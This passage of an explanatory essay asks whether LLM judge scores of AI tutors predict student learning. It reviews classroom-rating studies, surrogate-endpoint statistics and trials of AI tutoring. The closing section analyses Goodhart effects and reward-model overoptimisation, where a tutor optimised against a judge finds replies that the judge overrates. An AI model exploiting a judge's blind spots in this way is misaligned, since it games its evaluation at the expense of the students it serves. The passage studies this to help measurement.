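These estimates are noisy because a class has few students and a test covers only some of what they know. The correlation between a teacher's value-added in one year and in another was 0.48 in maths and 0.36 in English, according to *The MET Project Combines Three Measures for Teacher Evaluation* (2012), a summary of an article by the economist Thomas Kane.

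To compare the judges' ratings with value-added, the researchers used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of lessons and checks whether the two measures put them in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With a tau of 0.10, the measures put 55% of pairs in the same order. As with Spearman's correlation, leniency doesn't affect tau.

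### Sixteen models rate maths lessons

The study had 16 LLMs rate segments of lesson transcripts on seven qualities. Four came from the Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI), which uses a three-point scale: the teacher's explanations, the correction of student errors, the precision of mathematical language, and students' own questions and reasoning. The other three came from the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), which uses a seven-point scale: behaviour management, dialogue and classroom climate. Each model was tested with a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that added detail from the rubric. Certified observers, 63 for MQI and 19 for CLASS, had already rated the same lessons from video.

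The models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with the experts' ratings. Each model's ratings of different qualities also correlated with one another more strongly than the experts' did, which suggests that the models mostly scored a general impression of good teaching.

That impression was a poor guide to learning. For the correction of student errors, the typical tau with value-added was about −0.15, so the models and the value-added measures ordered only about 43% of pairs the same way, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with value-added, and many agreed less. Reasoning models did no better on either comparison than ordinary versions of the same models.

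A second analysis first adjusted value-added for differences between districts, schools and classes, among other things. Averaged across the models, tau was negative for all seven qualities:

| Quality | Average tau with adjusted value-added | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | −0.36 | −0.43 to −0.29 |
| Correction of student errors | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Teacher's explanations | −0.21 | −0.26 to −0.16 |
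| Precision of language | −0.18 | −0.23 to −0.13 |
| Classroom climate | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Dialogue | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.07 |

The adjustment may make the models look worse than they are, because it also removes differences in how well teachers know maths and their students' misconceptions. *Inferring constructs of effective teaching from classroom observations* found that observers' ratings were related somewhat more strongly to teachers' knowledge than to their students' gains. If LLM judges also give higher scores to knowledgeable teachers, the adjustment removes some of what the judges got right. The unadjusted analysis doesn't have this problem, and many of its values were negative too.

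### Why adding judges made it worse

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to combine several. Hardy and Kim averaged the models' ratings, giving more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge. For the correction of student errors, the median tau fell from about −0.15 to −0.28. They also tried keeping only the transcripts on which three models gave identical ratings. For behaviour management, tau fell below −0.2, although some of that change could be due to which lessons remained.

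The arithmetic of averaging explains the direction. Suppose each of $k$ judges has a correlation of $\rho$ with learning and the judges correlate at $r$ with each other. The correlation between their average and learning is then

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}}.$$

The square root is greater than 1 unless the judges are identical, so averaging moves a correlation further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. With $\rho = -0.15$ and $r = 0.5$, averaging three judges gives −0.18, and averaging a very large number would give −0.21. The formula is for ordinary correlations, but tau behaves similarly when it is small. If the team's judge gives different scores from one run to the next, averaging several runs is sensible, but it can't correct for wrong criteria for good teaching.

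### How much the model and the prompt matter

To find out whether a better model or prompt would have solved the problem, the researchers put each rating and the matching value-added score on a common scale and squared the difference between them. They then estimated how much of the variation in these squared errors came from each part of the design.

The choice of model accounted for 7% of the variation, the choice of prompt for 2%, and combinations of the two for another 2%. Much larger shares came from individual models misjudging specific qualities in specific lessons (19%) and from specific pairings of model and prompt misjudging specific lessons (14%). Another 24% was unexplained. Hardy and Kim conclude that switching models or rewriting prompts is unlikely to bring a reliable improvement.

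The percentages support this less than they seem to, because the choice of judge can matter even when it explains little of the variance in squared error. Suppose that ratings and value-added both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that one judge's ratings correlate at 0.2 with value-added while another's correlate at −0.2. The average squared error is $2 - 2r$, where $r$ is the correlation, or 1.6 for the first judge and 2.4 for the second. Any team would want the first judge, but the choice between the two would account for only about 2% of the variance because squared errors vary so much from lesson to lesson.

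The 2% for prompts is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 58%. The study takes this as a sign that prompts are brittle, meaning that they occasionally do great harm. But the interval may be wide because three prompts are too few to estimate the variation among prompts well.

The models that agreed more closely with experts did not track student learning more closely. Even if one of the 16 models was a good judge of learning, the team would not have identified it from 200 human ratings.

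The researchers suspect that the models share a bias because they learned from similar internet text, which contains very little real classroom talk. When the analysis kept the direction of each error, the share of error common to all models for a given quality and lesson rose from 4% to 12%, so the models tend to err in the same direction. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't vary the models' training data.

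### How far to trust the result

Random noise in value-added pulls a correlation towards zero. This could explain why the models did little better than chance, but it is a poor explanation for negative values across seven qualities. The main analysis's correction for noise doesn't explain the signs either, because it divided every tau by the same positive number, which moved the values further from zero without changing their signs.

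A more serious concern is that the sample of lessons may be unrepresentative by chance. The study collected 103,148 ratings, or roughly 300 rated transcript segments for each combination of model, prompt and quality. If those segments were independent, the 95% margin of error around a tau near zero would be about 0.08. The real margin is wider because segments from the same teacher in the same year share one value-added score. All 16 models rated the same lessons, so an unrepresentative sample would affect all of their results.

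The students may also have influenced the ratings. A transcript full of patient correction probably comes from a class that makes many mistakes. If the models give higher scores for more correction, they will favour teachers whose students are struggling, and value-added may not fully adjust for how hard those students are to teach. The Shanker Institute's *Student Sorting And Teacher Classroom Observations* describes an analysis by Rachel Garrett and Matthew Steinberg in which human observers' scores were also sensitive to which students a teacher had been given. This matters for comparing A and B because they answered different students. If B's students were more confused, B had more opportunities to look like a good teacher.

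The models also had less information than the observers, because they read only a short stretch of a lesson while the observers could see the room. Behaviour management, which had the worst adjusted result, is especially hard to judge from words. A text-based tutor's log contains everything the tutor and the student wrote, so a judge of tutoring has a fairer task.

Still, the experts' ratings show that the lessons contained some information about learning. In a separate check, the ratings had a tau with value-added of 0.12 for precise language, 0.07 for behaviour management, and 0.02 for both dialogue and the correction of errors. A tau of 0.02 means agreement on 51% of pairs, which is barely better than chance. The models' most striking failure, the −0.28 for combined judges, was on one of these two qualities. The experts' ratings for the correction of errors passed only five of seven tests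 for a real positive signal, while their ratings for the other three qualities passed all seven.

The models named in the study, such as DeepSeek-R1 and versions of GPT-3.5, are more than a year old, and current models may do better. No one seems to have independently replicated the study yet. It is good evidence that a plausible judge can be wrong about learning, but one set of maths lessons can't establish that judges of AI tutoring usually rank tutors backwards.

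### Assistance level and exam scores

Evidence from real conversations with an AI tutor is less alarming but also less conclusive. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* used logs from an introductory university course on AI, in which 203 students could consult GPT-4o-mini on their programming assignments but not in their exams. A judge, also GPT-4o-mini, placed 14,637 replies on a five-level scale:

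| Level | What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no real help | 2.2% |
| 1 | Asks the student to think or try first | 2.0% |
| 2 | Hints at a relevant idea or the place of an error | 0.3% |
| 3 | Explains an approach that the student must still apply | 40.3% |
| 4 | Gives a complete solution | 55.2% |

The researchers first predicted each student's exam score from earlier results and from the kinds of message the student had sent. They then added the average level of help the student had received and measured how much more of the variance in exam scores the model explained:

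| Exam | Students | Explained without assistance level | Explained with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 12.3% | 14.3% | 0.072 |
| 2 | 173 | 30.3% | 31.4% | 0.104 |
| 3 | 173 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 0.149 |

None of the improvements was statistically significant. More direct help predicted slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

An extra 1 or 2 percentage points corresponds to correlations of about 0.15, 0.13 and −0.11 after accounting for the other predictors. Correlations between expert observers' ratings and value-added are often no larger. With so few students, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it was at least about 3 to 5 points. Its results can rule out a strong relationship between assistance level and exam scores in this course, but not one of the size that researchers usually find.

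The range of help was also very narrow, with more than 95% of replies at the top two levels, so the data provide almost no evidence about students who mainly get hints. The judge was weakest at telling complete solutions from explanations, which was the most important distinction. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.53, compared with 0.90 between the two human annotators, and 57 of its 73 errors were complete solutions labelled as explanations. Random errors of this kind make a real relationship harder to detect.

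Nobody assigned the level of help, so it depended partly on what students requested. Requests to write something got the most direct replies, averaging level 3.72, while questions about the assignment or existing code averaged 3.27. Students who relied on the tutor to write code may have differed, in ways that earlier grades don't capture, from those who asked about concepts.

Controlling for the kinds of message creates a different problem, because it removes part of the benefit of explaining if explanations prompt questions that help students learn. After an explanation, 40.5% of students' next messages were questions about concepts, compared with 26.0% after a complete solution. An experiment that varied the level of help would avoid both problems.

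### People misjudge learning too

It would be unfair to hold LLM judges to a standard that people don't meet. The largest test of human observers was the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, the other study with both ratings and learning data. The Gates Foundation's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012) compared scores from five observation instruments with achievement gains for 1,333 teachers and found a positive association for all five. Guarino and Stacy's *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012) describes the relationship as weak and the reliability of the scores as somewhat low.

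Hardy and Kim cite the project's correlations between ratings and value-added, which were 0.09 for MQI and 0.18 for CLASS. Even at 0.18, ratings account for only about 3% of the variation in value-added. By the earlier formula for chained correlations, a judge that correlates at 0.775 with such ratings could correlate with learning anywhere from −0.48 to 0.76.

Some of the weakness comes from judging a teacher on too little evidence. The MET project found that observers need to see several lessons to describe a teacher's practice reliably. The team has an advantage because it can average over hundreds of replies from each tutor.

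Students' ratings of teaching have a mixed record as a measure of how much they learn. At universities, the usual evidence comes from courses in which many sections take the same exam, so researchers can check whether sections with better-rated instructors get higher marks. Early reviews of these studies found a moderate correlation. Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez reanalysed them in 2017 and concluded that the correlation was a product of small studies and publication bias. The large studies showed little or no relationship between ratings and learning.

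The MET project was more positive about ratings from younger students. According to NCTQ, a teacher-policy group, the project's researchers considered surveys of students, some as young as fourth grade, the best measure after value-added. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a child who spends a year with a teacher may have more to report than an undergraduate rating a lecturer.

An experiment at Harvard suggests why students can misjudge their own learning. In a study reported in 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned physics students to either a polished lecture or a class on the same material in which they worked on problems. The students who worked on problems scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less. Working through a problem makes students notice what they don't understand, while a clear lecture can make them think they understand more than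 they do.

A tutor that explains everything fluently could have the same advantage over one that makes students work. If the team's logs include thumbs-up ratings, those ratings may favour the version that asks less of the student. Enjoyment and effort aren't reliable signs of learning either. Adak and colleagues mention a tutoring system, Ruffle&Riley, that increased students' engagement but had no significant short-term learning advantage over reading.

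### Automated scores that did track learning

Some automated measures have done better, including one that Demszky and Hill (2022), in *The NCTE Transcripts*, tested on the same collection of maths lessons. They didn't ask a model how good the teaching was. Instead, they trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to recognise specific moves in the conversation from examples that experts had labelled. It counted three moves that research on classroom dialogue considers valuable:

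- uptake, in which the teacher builds on something a student said
- focusing questions, which probe the student's thinking, such as "How come you can't put it there?"
- student reasoning, in which a student explains an idea

They averaged the counts over all of a teacher's recorded lessons in a year and compared them with that year's value-added, controlling for teacher and class characteristics. Each additional instance per 7.5 minutes was associated with value-added 0.12 standard deviations higher for uptake, 0.23 for focusing questions and 0.19 for student reasoning. The percentage of words spoken by students was not significantly related to value-added, so the results don't simply reflect how much students talked.

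The associations were significant at the 5% level, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.04, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for the seven measures that the study compared with value-added. Still, the associations for all three moves were in the expected direction, and the moves were also associated with higher ratings from expert observers.

The model recognised the moves imperfectly, with an F1 of only 0.50 for focusing questions, yet its counts were still related to learning. Random mistakes about single remarks partly average out over a year of lessons, so a judge with mediocre agreement on individual replies may still be useful for comparing averages. Systematic mistakes, such as counting every question as a focusing question, don't average out.

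Two other studies found similar results. Jing Liu and Julie Cohen used automated text measures to identify interactive, student-centred teaching in English lessons from the MET project, and Demszky and Hill report that this kind of teaching was positively related to value-added. In *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (2025), Hardy, who also co-wrote the negative study, built custom models to rate classroom transcripts. The models agreed with human raters better than the average human rater did, and their combined scores were aligned with student learning.

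There is less evidence about tutoring itself. Mark Abdelshiheed, Jennifer Jacobs and Sidney D'Mello reported in 2024 that human tutors' conversational moves predicted maths achievement better when combined with how well students had mastered their practice problems. This fits the finding from TutorMoments that good help depends on what the student needs, and it suggests that a judge should be given information about the student's progress as well as the tutor's words.

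Unlike the 16 general-purpose judges, the successful measures used models trained on experts' labels and based their scores on more than a single segment of teaching. Demszky and Hill also counted observable moves, which leaves less room for a general impression. No study has changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The team can easily copy some of them by having its judge answer narrow questions, such as whether the tutor built on the student's last idea, and averaging the answers over many sessions.

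That would still not show whether making a tutor use these moves more often helps students learn. Teachers who ask focusing questions may also plan better lessons or set better problems, which could be why their students gain more. Demszky and Hill recommend testing this by randomly assigning some teachers to training in the moves and measuring what their students learn.

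## Whether a gain in judge score predicts a gain in learning

The same caution applies to the team's judge. Even if students in highly rated sessions learn more, B could raise the score without changing whatever helped those students learn.

In *StudentBench*, for instance, Northcutt and colleagues found that students who answered ten more maths practice problems correctly gained 5.6 percentage points more on the test afterwards, after allowing for their starting scores. But motivated students probably practise more and also learn more for other reasons, so a team that raised the number of correct answers by setting easier problems shouldn't expect another 5.6 points for every ten extra correct answers.

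Statisticians call a proxy a surrogate when they use it to infer how a change affects the outcome that matters. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where researchers would like to judge a drug by a quick measurement such as blood pressure instead of waiting years to see who survives.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can replace the outcome in a trial. Suppose the team randomly assigns students to A or B, has the judge score each student's sessions, and then gives everyone a test. The judge score meets the criteria if:

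1. the version affects the judge score,
2. the version affects test results,
3. the judge score predicts test results, and
4. among students with the same judge score, test results don't depend on the version.

The fourth condition is $Y \perp T \mid S$, where $T$ is the version, $S$ is the judge score and $Y$ is the test result. This is demanding, because among students whose sessions got the same score, test results must not depend on the version. Suppose that students whose sessions scored 4 out of 5 average 70% on the test if they had A and 64% if they had B. The versions must then differ in some way that affects learning and that the judge score doesn't capture, so the score can't account for the whole effect of switching.

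*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) points out that developers of LLM products usually can't check this condition, because they score outputs on a fixed set of tasks that no real user sees. A tutoring team can check it by scoring real sessions, but only after running the trial it wanted to avoid.

### The surrogate paradox

B can raise the average judge score and still lower average learning, even if higher scores go with more learning. Suppose four-fifths of the students are confident and learn equally well whatever the tutor does. The rest are struggling, and each extra point on the judge's scale raises their test results by 5 points. B raises the score by 1 point in the confident students' sessions and lowers it by 1 point in the struggling students' sessions. The average judge score then rises by 0.6 points, while the average test result falls by 1 point.

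This is the surrogate paradox. It can also arise when a change affects learning in a way that the score doesn't measure. For example, if B's patient questions make every exercise take twice as long, students may finish only half as many and so learn less.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), the high-school maths experiment mentioned at the start, comes close to a real case, with practice scores in place of judge scores. A plain GPT-4 chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions raised them by 127%. On a later exam without help, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had one, while the hint version made no clear difference. Students who do well in practice normally do well in exams, but here a large rise in practice scores came with a fall in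 exam scores. The practice scores ranked the two chatbots correctly but were misleading about whether either was better than no chatbot.

### The surrogate index

Several proxies together may capture what one misses. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed the surrogate index, a way to estimate long-term effects from short-term measures. The team would start with last year's students, for whom it has both the proxies and exam results, and fit a model that predicts one from the other. It would then run a short experiment with A and B, put each student's proxies into the model, and compare the average predictions:

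$$\hat{\tau} = \text{average of } \mu(X,S) \text{ under B} - \text{average of } \mu(X,S) \text{ under A}.$$

Here $\mu(X,S)$ is the predicted exam result for a student with background $X$ and proxies $S$. The method resembles calibrating judge scores to teachers' ratings, but uses exam results instead of ratings.

Suppose the model adds 5 exam points for each point of judge score and 0.3 for each percentage point in the share of follow-up problems the student solves alone. If B raises the judge score by 0.2, and so would be chosen on judge score alone, but lowers that share by 5 percentage points, its predicted effect is $5 \times 0.2 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.5$ exam points.

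The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the proxies together capture all of the change's effect on exam results, which is Prentice's fourth condition applied to the whole set. The second, comparability, is that the proxies predict exam results in the new experiment the same way they did last year. Comparability would fail if last year's students solved the follow-up problems alone and B's students can get help with them.

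In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) adapt the surrogate index to experiments in which LLMs stand in for human participants, much as simulated students do. They recommend averaging several LLM responses for each person, because the randomness in a single response weakens its relationship with the human outcome. They also conclude that verifying the method's assumptions for a new change generally requires human outcomes.

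### Comparing changes instead of students

In Schultzberg's approach, the team would record how each new prompt or model it has already tried affected both the judge score and learning. The judge has trial-level surrogacy to the extent that the effect on the score predicts the effect on learning across many such changes. The idea comes from clinical research, where each trial of a treatment supplies one pair of effects.

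Schultzberg proves that this property and Prentice's criteria are logically independent, using two small constructed examples. The first works like this for a tutor:

| Change to the tutor | Effect on judge score | Learning per extra point of score within the trial | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hints | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| More praise | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| More questions | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
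| Longer recaps | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each trial, the judge score fully explains the change's effect on learning, so Prentice's criteria hold. But if the team knows only that its next change raised the score by 2 points, learning is as likely to have fallen as risen.

In the second example, every change raises the judge score and the test score by the same amount. Among students using the same version, however, differences in the judge score are random and don't predict who learns more. Prentice's fourth condition fails, even though the average judge score perfectly predicts which changes help.

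The classroom evidence is therefore less decisive than it seems. A judge whose scores correlate poorly with learning across lessons might still predict how changes to a tutor affect learning, and a judge whose scores correlate well might not. One past trial isn't enough to tell either, because it shows only how one change affected judge scores and learning, and the next change may affect them differently.

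### How noise hides the relationship

A team with a record of past changes will usually underestimate the judge, because both effects in each pair contain random error. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variance in the true effects on the outcome that the true effects on the judge score explain. The share that the team observes tends towards

$$\kappa_S\,\kappa_Y\,R^2,$$

where $\kappa_S$ and $\kappa_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two kinds of estimate. Each is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the error variance.

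In Schultzberg's main example, about a customer-support chatbot, $R^2$ is 0.6. The effects on the judge score have a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, so their reliability is 0.8. The effects on the outcome have equal true and error variance, so their reliability is 0.5. The observed share is then $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, which is low enough that a team could easily discard a useful judge.

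The remedy is to subtract the known error variances before calculating $R^2$. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 past changes with as much noise as signal and a true $R^2$ of 0.5. On average, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 and the corrected one was too high by only 0.03. Individual corrected estimates still missed by about 0.17, so even 200 past changes give only a rough estimate of how well a judge predicts learning gains.

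### A rule for shipping, testing or dropping a change

Schultzberg turns the relationship into a rule for handling a new change once its effect on the judge score is known. The team chooses the risk it will accept, for example 10%. It releases the change without a live test if there is at most a 10% chance that the true effect on the outcome is zero or negative. It drops the change if there is at most a 10% chance that the effect is positive. Otherwise, it runs a live test with real users.

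Assuming that the effects follow a normal distribution and that the team knows the relationship exactly, the customer-support example gives these results:

| $R^2$ | Judge gain needed to ship | Shipped | Dropped | Sent to a live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even an impressive judge, one that explains 60% of the variance, would let the team skip only a fifth of its trials. The team must also estimate the relationship between gains in judge score and gains in learning from its records of past changes. With a 5% limit on harmful releases, the estimated rule exceeded the limit in 20% of simulated records with 100 past changes and in 6% of those with 400.

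Pooling different kinds of changes can make a judge look much better than it is. Suppose new prompts tend to lower both the judge score and learning, new models tend to raise both, and the judge score doesn't predict learning within either group. Schultzberg constructs a case like this in which $R^2$ is zero within each group and 0.81 across the pooled data. The judge would only be separating new models from new prompts, which the team can do without it.

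Using the same students for both measurements can also exaggerate how well judge scores predict learning. If B happens to get stronger students, their sessions may score higher and their test results will be better, even if B is no improvement. In Schultzberg's simulations, a true $R^2$ of 0.60 appeared as 0.86 when the errors in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.3, and as 0.98 when the correlation was 0.5. The team could reduce this problem by taking judge scores from a random half of each version's students and test results from the other half.

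A record of past trials can mislead in the same way if the team ran trials only for changes that had already raised the judge score. If the judge is more lenient towards one version than another, the measured effect on the score is biased, and scoring more replies doesn't correct it.

### Headlines, not lessons

Schultzberg tried the method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments in which a website randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. Schultzberg then compared the difference in rating with the difference in click rate for 183 pairs of headlines.

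After the correction, effects on the judge's rating explained only 2.3% of the variance in effects on clicks. Noise can't explain this weak relationship, because the reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship a headline without a test, so it sent all 183 to a live test.

The result is weak evidence about tutoring judges because it comes from headlines rather than lessons. It is also weak evidence against judges of headlines, since a vague headline may attract more clicks than a clear one. Using LLM outcomes on data from the same archive, Persson and colleagues recovered 39% of the effect on human readers without calibration and closed the gap with it. But tutoring judges may suffer from a similar mismatch between what they score and the outcome that matters. A rubric describes what teachers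 value in a reply, and a judge can measure that precisely without predicting what students will remember.

### How many tutoring trials it would take

To apply Schultzberg's rule to a tutor, a team would need about 100 to 400 trials of comparable changes, each with a judge score and a learning outcome. Nothing close to this exists; Adak and colleagues found only ten studies that measured real learners' gains.

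The trials would need a very large number of students. Suppose the true effects of changes to a tutor have a standard deviation of 0.05, measured in standard deviations of test scores. A trial with 400 students per version has an error variance of about $2/400 = 0.005$. The true variance is 0.0025, so the reliability is only 0.33. Two hundred such trials would need 160,000 students. With 1,570 students per version, the reliability rises to 0.66 and the total to 628,000. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce these numbers, but they would still be more than a small team could recruit.

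A large platform could start with short-term outcomes. Khan Academy already measures next-item correctness in its experiments and could compare the effects on that measure with the effects on its judges' scores. This would show whether a judge's scores predict success on the next problem, but not whether they predict success on an exam months later.

Schools may also be able to run trials faster. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes rapid randomised trials of Medly, an AI platform for GCSE science, which pupils in England usually take at 16. However, the trials compare Medly with students' ordinary revision, so they don't provide the pair of effects the team needs for a change from one version of a tutor to another.

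### Trials with and without a tutor

Trials that compare students with and without AI tutoring have found both positive and negative effects. Bastani and colleagues found that a plain chatbot lowered exam scores. Oreopoulos and Low found small gains in Tennessee schools, where students seldom used the tutor.

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed their own AI tools, from practice tutors to simulated business meetings. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The students, the teachers' involvement and the tools differ so much between these trials that we can't infer from their effects how much the quality of the tutor's replies matters.

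A judge also couldn't have predicted the effects in the way trial-level surrogacy requires. Students without a tutor receive no replies to score, so there is no difference in judge scores to compare with the difference in learning.

None of these trials seems to have reported LLM judge scores for its sessions alongside the learning results, but some measured other proxies. In the trial across 19 universities, exam scores rose, while engagement fell by 0.07 standard deviations and satisfaction in course evaluations fell by 0.11. Neither fall was distinguishable from zero, so a team relying on either measure would have missed the gain in exam scores.

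A different survey, by Li and colleagues, would have given a much more favorable impression. Among students who had used the AI tools, those who said the tools improved the course outnumbered those who said they made it worse by 16 to 1. Only 2,019 of the 4,898 invited students responded, and the survey had no control group. Still, whether satisfaction "predicted" the gain depends on whether the survey asks about the course or about the AI.

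The quality of students' work can be even more misleading. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Access to AI raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations on an immediate test without help and by 0.21 on another a week later. But the students who got the best essay ratings were not the ones who retained the most:

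| How students used AI | Essay written with AI available | Essay a week later without AI | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write for them | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| To explain and assist | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |

The figures are differences from the control group in standard deviations. Students chose how to use the AI, and only about seven used it purely to write for them, so the later differences are very uncertain. Contractor and Reyes also had an LLM classify the chat logs, and it agreed with a human coder 87% of the time on whether the AI had done work for the student. No other trial here came closer to using an LLM judge, but the LLM classified how students used the AI and did not score how well the AI taught.

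### Trials that compare tutors

Experiments that compare two ways of using the same AI tool are closer to the choice between A and B. Contractor and Reyes identify six that steered a random subset of learners away from having the AI do the work. In four, later test scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, including a difference of 0.18 between the two chatbots that Bastani and colleagues tested. In a fifth, a scaffolded tutor produced gains indistinguishable from those with ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance reduced how often students pasted in questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

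A judge that penalises answer leakage would presumably have given a higher score to the hint-giving chatbot in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, and that would have been correct. The six results give some reason to expect that discouraging students from outsourcing their work will help them learn. They provide much less evidence about judge scores, because several of the experiments changed the instructions to students, not the tutor's replies. In the last experiment, students' behaviour improved by a plausible measure, but their exam scores did not.

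One comparison between an AI tutor and human tutors is encouraging because both the teaching score and the learning outcome favoured the AI tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 165 pupils in UK secondary schools to chat with LearnLM or with human tutors on a maths platform. Pupils with LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. In *MathTutorBench*, the reward model had scored LearnLM's replies above teachers' replies about two-thirds of the time. But human tutors supervised LearnLM in the trial, and the benchmark may have used a different version of the model.

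Expert preferences between AI tutors are harder to check. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, educators who played the student found Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goal, but experts who read the same conversations preferred Gemini. No students took a test, so the results can't show which group was right. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) criticizes a Google evaluation of five AI systems for comparing expert tutors' preferences without measuring the systems' effects on students.

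*StudentBench* comes closest to testing trial-level surrogacy in tutoring. Northcutt and colleagues randomly assigned students to different AI tutors and measured their learning when they worked without help. Twelve of the tutors taught both maths and verbal reasoning. Text rules that counted teaching moves in the conversations clearly separated these twelve tutors, scoring them from about 66 to 89 out of 100, but the rank correlation between these scores and the tutors' average learning gains was −0.01.

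The learning gains were too noisy for this to be a fair test. They ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points, each with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Chance alone would produce roughly four-fifths of the variance between the tutors, and Northcutt and colleagues found no significant differences among them. Even a perfect measure of teaching would be expected to correlate with these gains at only about 0.4. The text rules were also cruder than a good LLM judge, since each one checked only whether a move appeared often enough in a session.

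*MathTutorBench* found that a prompt listing good teaching behaviours greatly improved GPT-4o's teaching score. Northcutt and colleagues also measured how much students learned with short prompts and with longer ones that told the tutor to let students attempt a problem before giving hints and to ask them for explanations. In a pilot with three models, students gained 14.3 points with the short prompts and 8.9 with the long ones. In later groups with two other models, the long prompts did better by 3.6 and 4.6 points after adjustment for starting scores. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the later groups took part at different times, so it is still unclear whether such prompts help or harm learning.

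The researchers have released their de-identified data, so another team could run its own LLM judge on the conversations and compare the scores with the learning gains without recruiting students. With only a dozen tutors and such noisy gains, this comparison could show that a judge is badly wrong, but not that it is good enough to replace a trial.

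## Why optimising a judge score can lower the quality it measures

Even a judge that did well in such a comparison could fail once the team began to optimise its score, by selecting high-scoring replies or training a tutor to produce them. Researchers measure the link between score and quality on ordinary replies, and it may not hold for the unusual ones that optimisation finds. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link can break: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together, but only some make a tutor worse.

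### Picking the best of 16 replies

Suppose tutor B drafts 16 replies to each message and sends the one with the highest judge score. Scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.5. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected quality of the chosen reply is the correlation times that figure, or

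$$0.5 \times 1.77 \approx 0.88$$

standard deviations above the average draft.

Selecting the reply with the highest judge score raises quality less than it raises the score, because a reply can score highly by being good or by being overrated. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Suppose each score is the reply's quality plus independent noise. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of the quality. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the winning score is then about 3.53 above average, but the winning reply's quality is only about 0.88 above average. A team that treated the gain in score as a gain in quality would expect four times the improvement it gets.

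That is disappointing, but students still receive better replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected quality rises in a straight line with the score. The slope is

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}},$$

which is always positive. With the best of 100 drafts the true gain would be 1.25 standard deviations, and with the best of 1,000 it would be 1.62. Each extra draft adds less than the one before, but none of them lowers expected quality.

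*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this kind of failure is the easiest to correct because one can discount extreme scores in advance. The team's calibration map does roughly that. Optimising the judge score lowers quality only if something else goes wrong.

### When the relationship bends

In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks quality among ordinary replies but not among extreme ones. Suppose the replies in the team's logs contain between zero and two questions, and those with more questions tend to be better. A judge that gives credit for every question will agree well with teachers' ratings of these replies. A tutor optimised against that judge might ask eight questions at once, far more than in any reply the teachers rated, and a student who is already stuck might answer none of them.

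Rare errors by the judge can have the same effect. Suppose that 1% of B's drafts are two standard deviations worse than average, but the judge gives them top marks. The other 99% behave as in the earlier example. Expected quality, in standard deviations, is then:

| Drafts per message | Without the misjudged drafts | With 1% misjudged drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
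| 16 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 1.17 | −0.33 |

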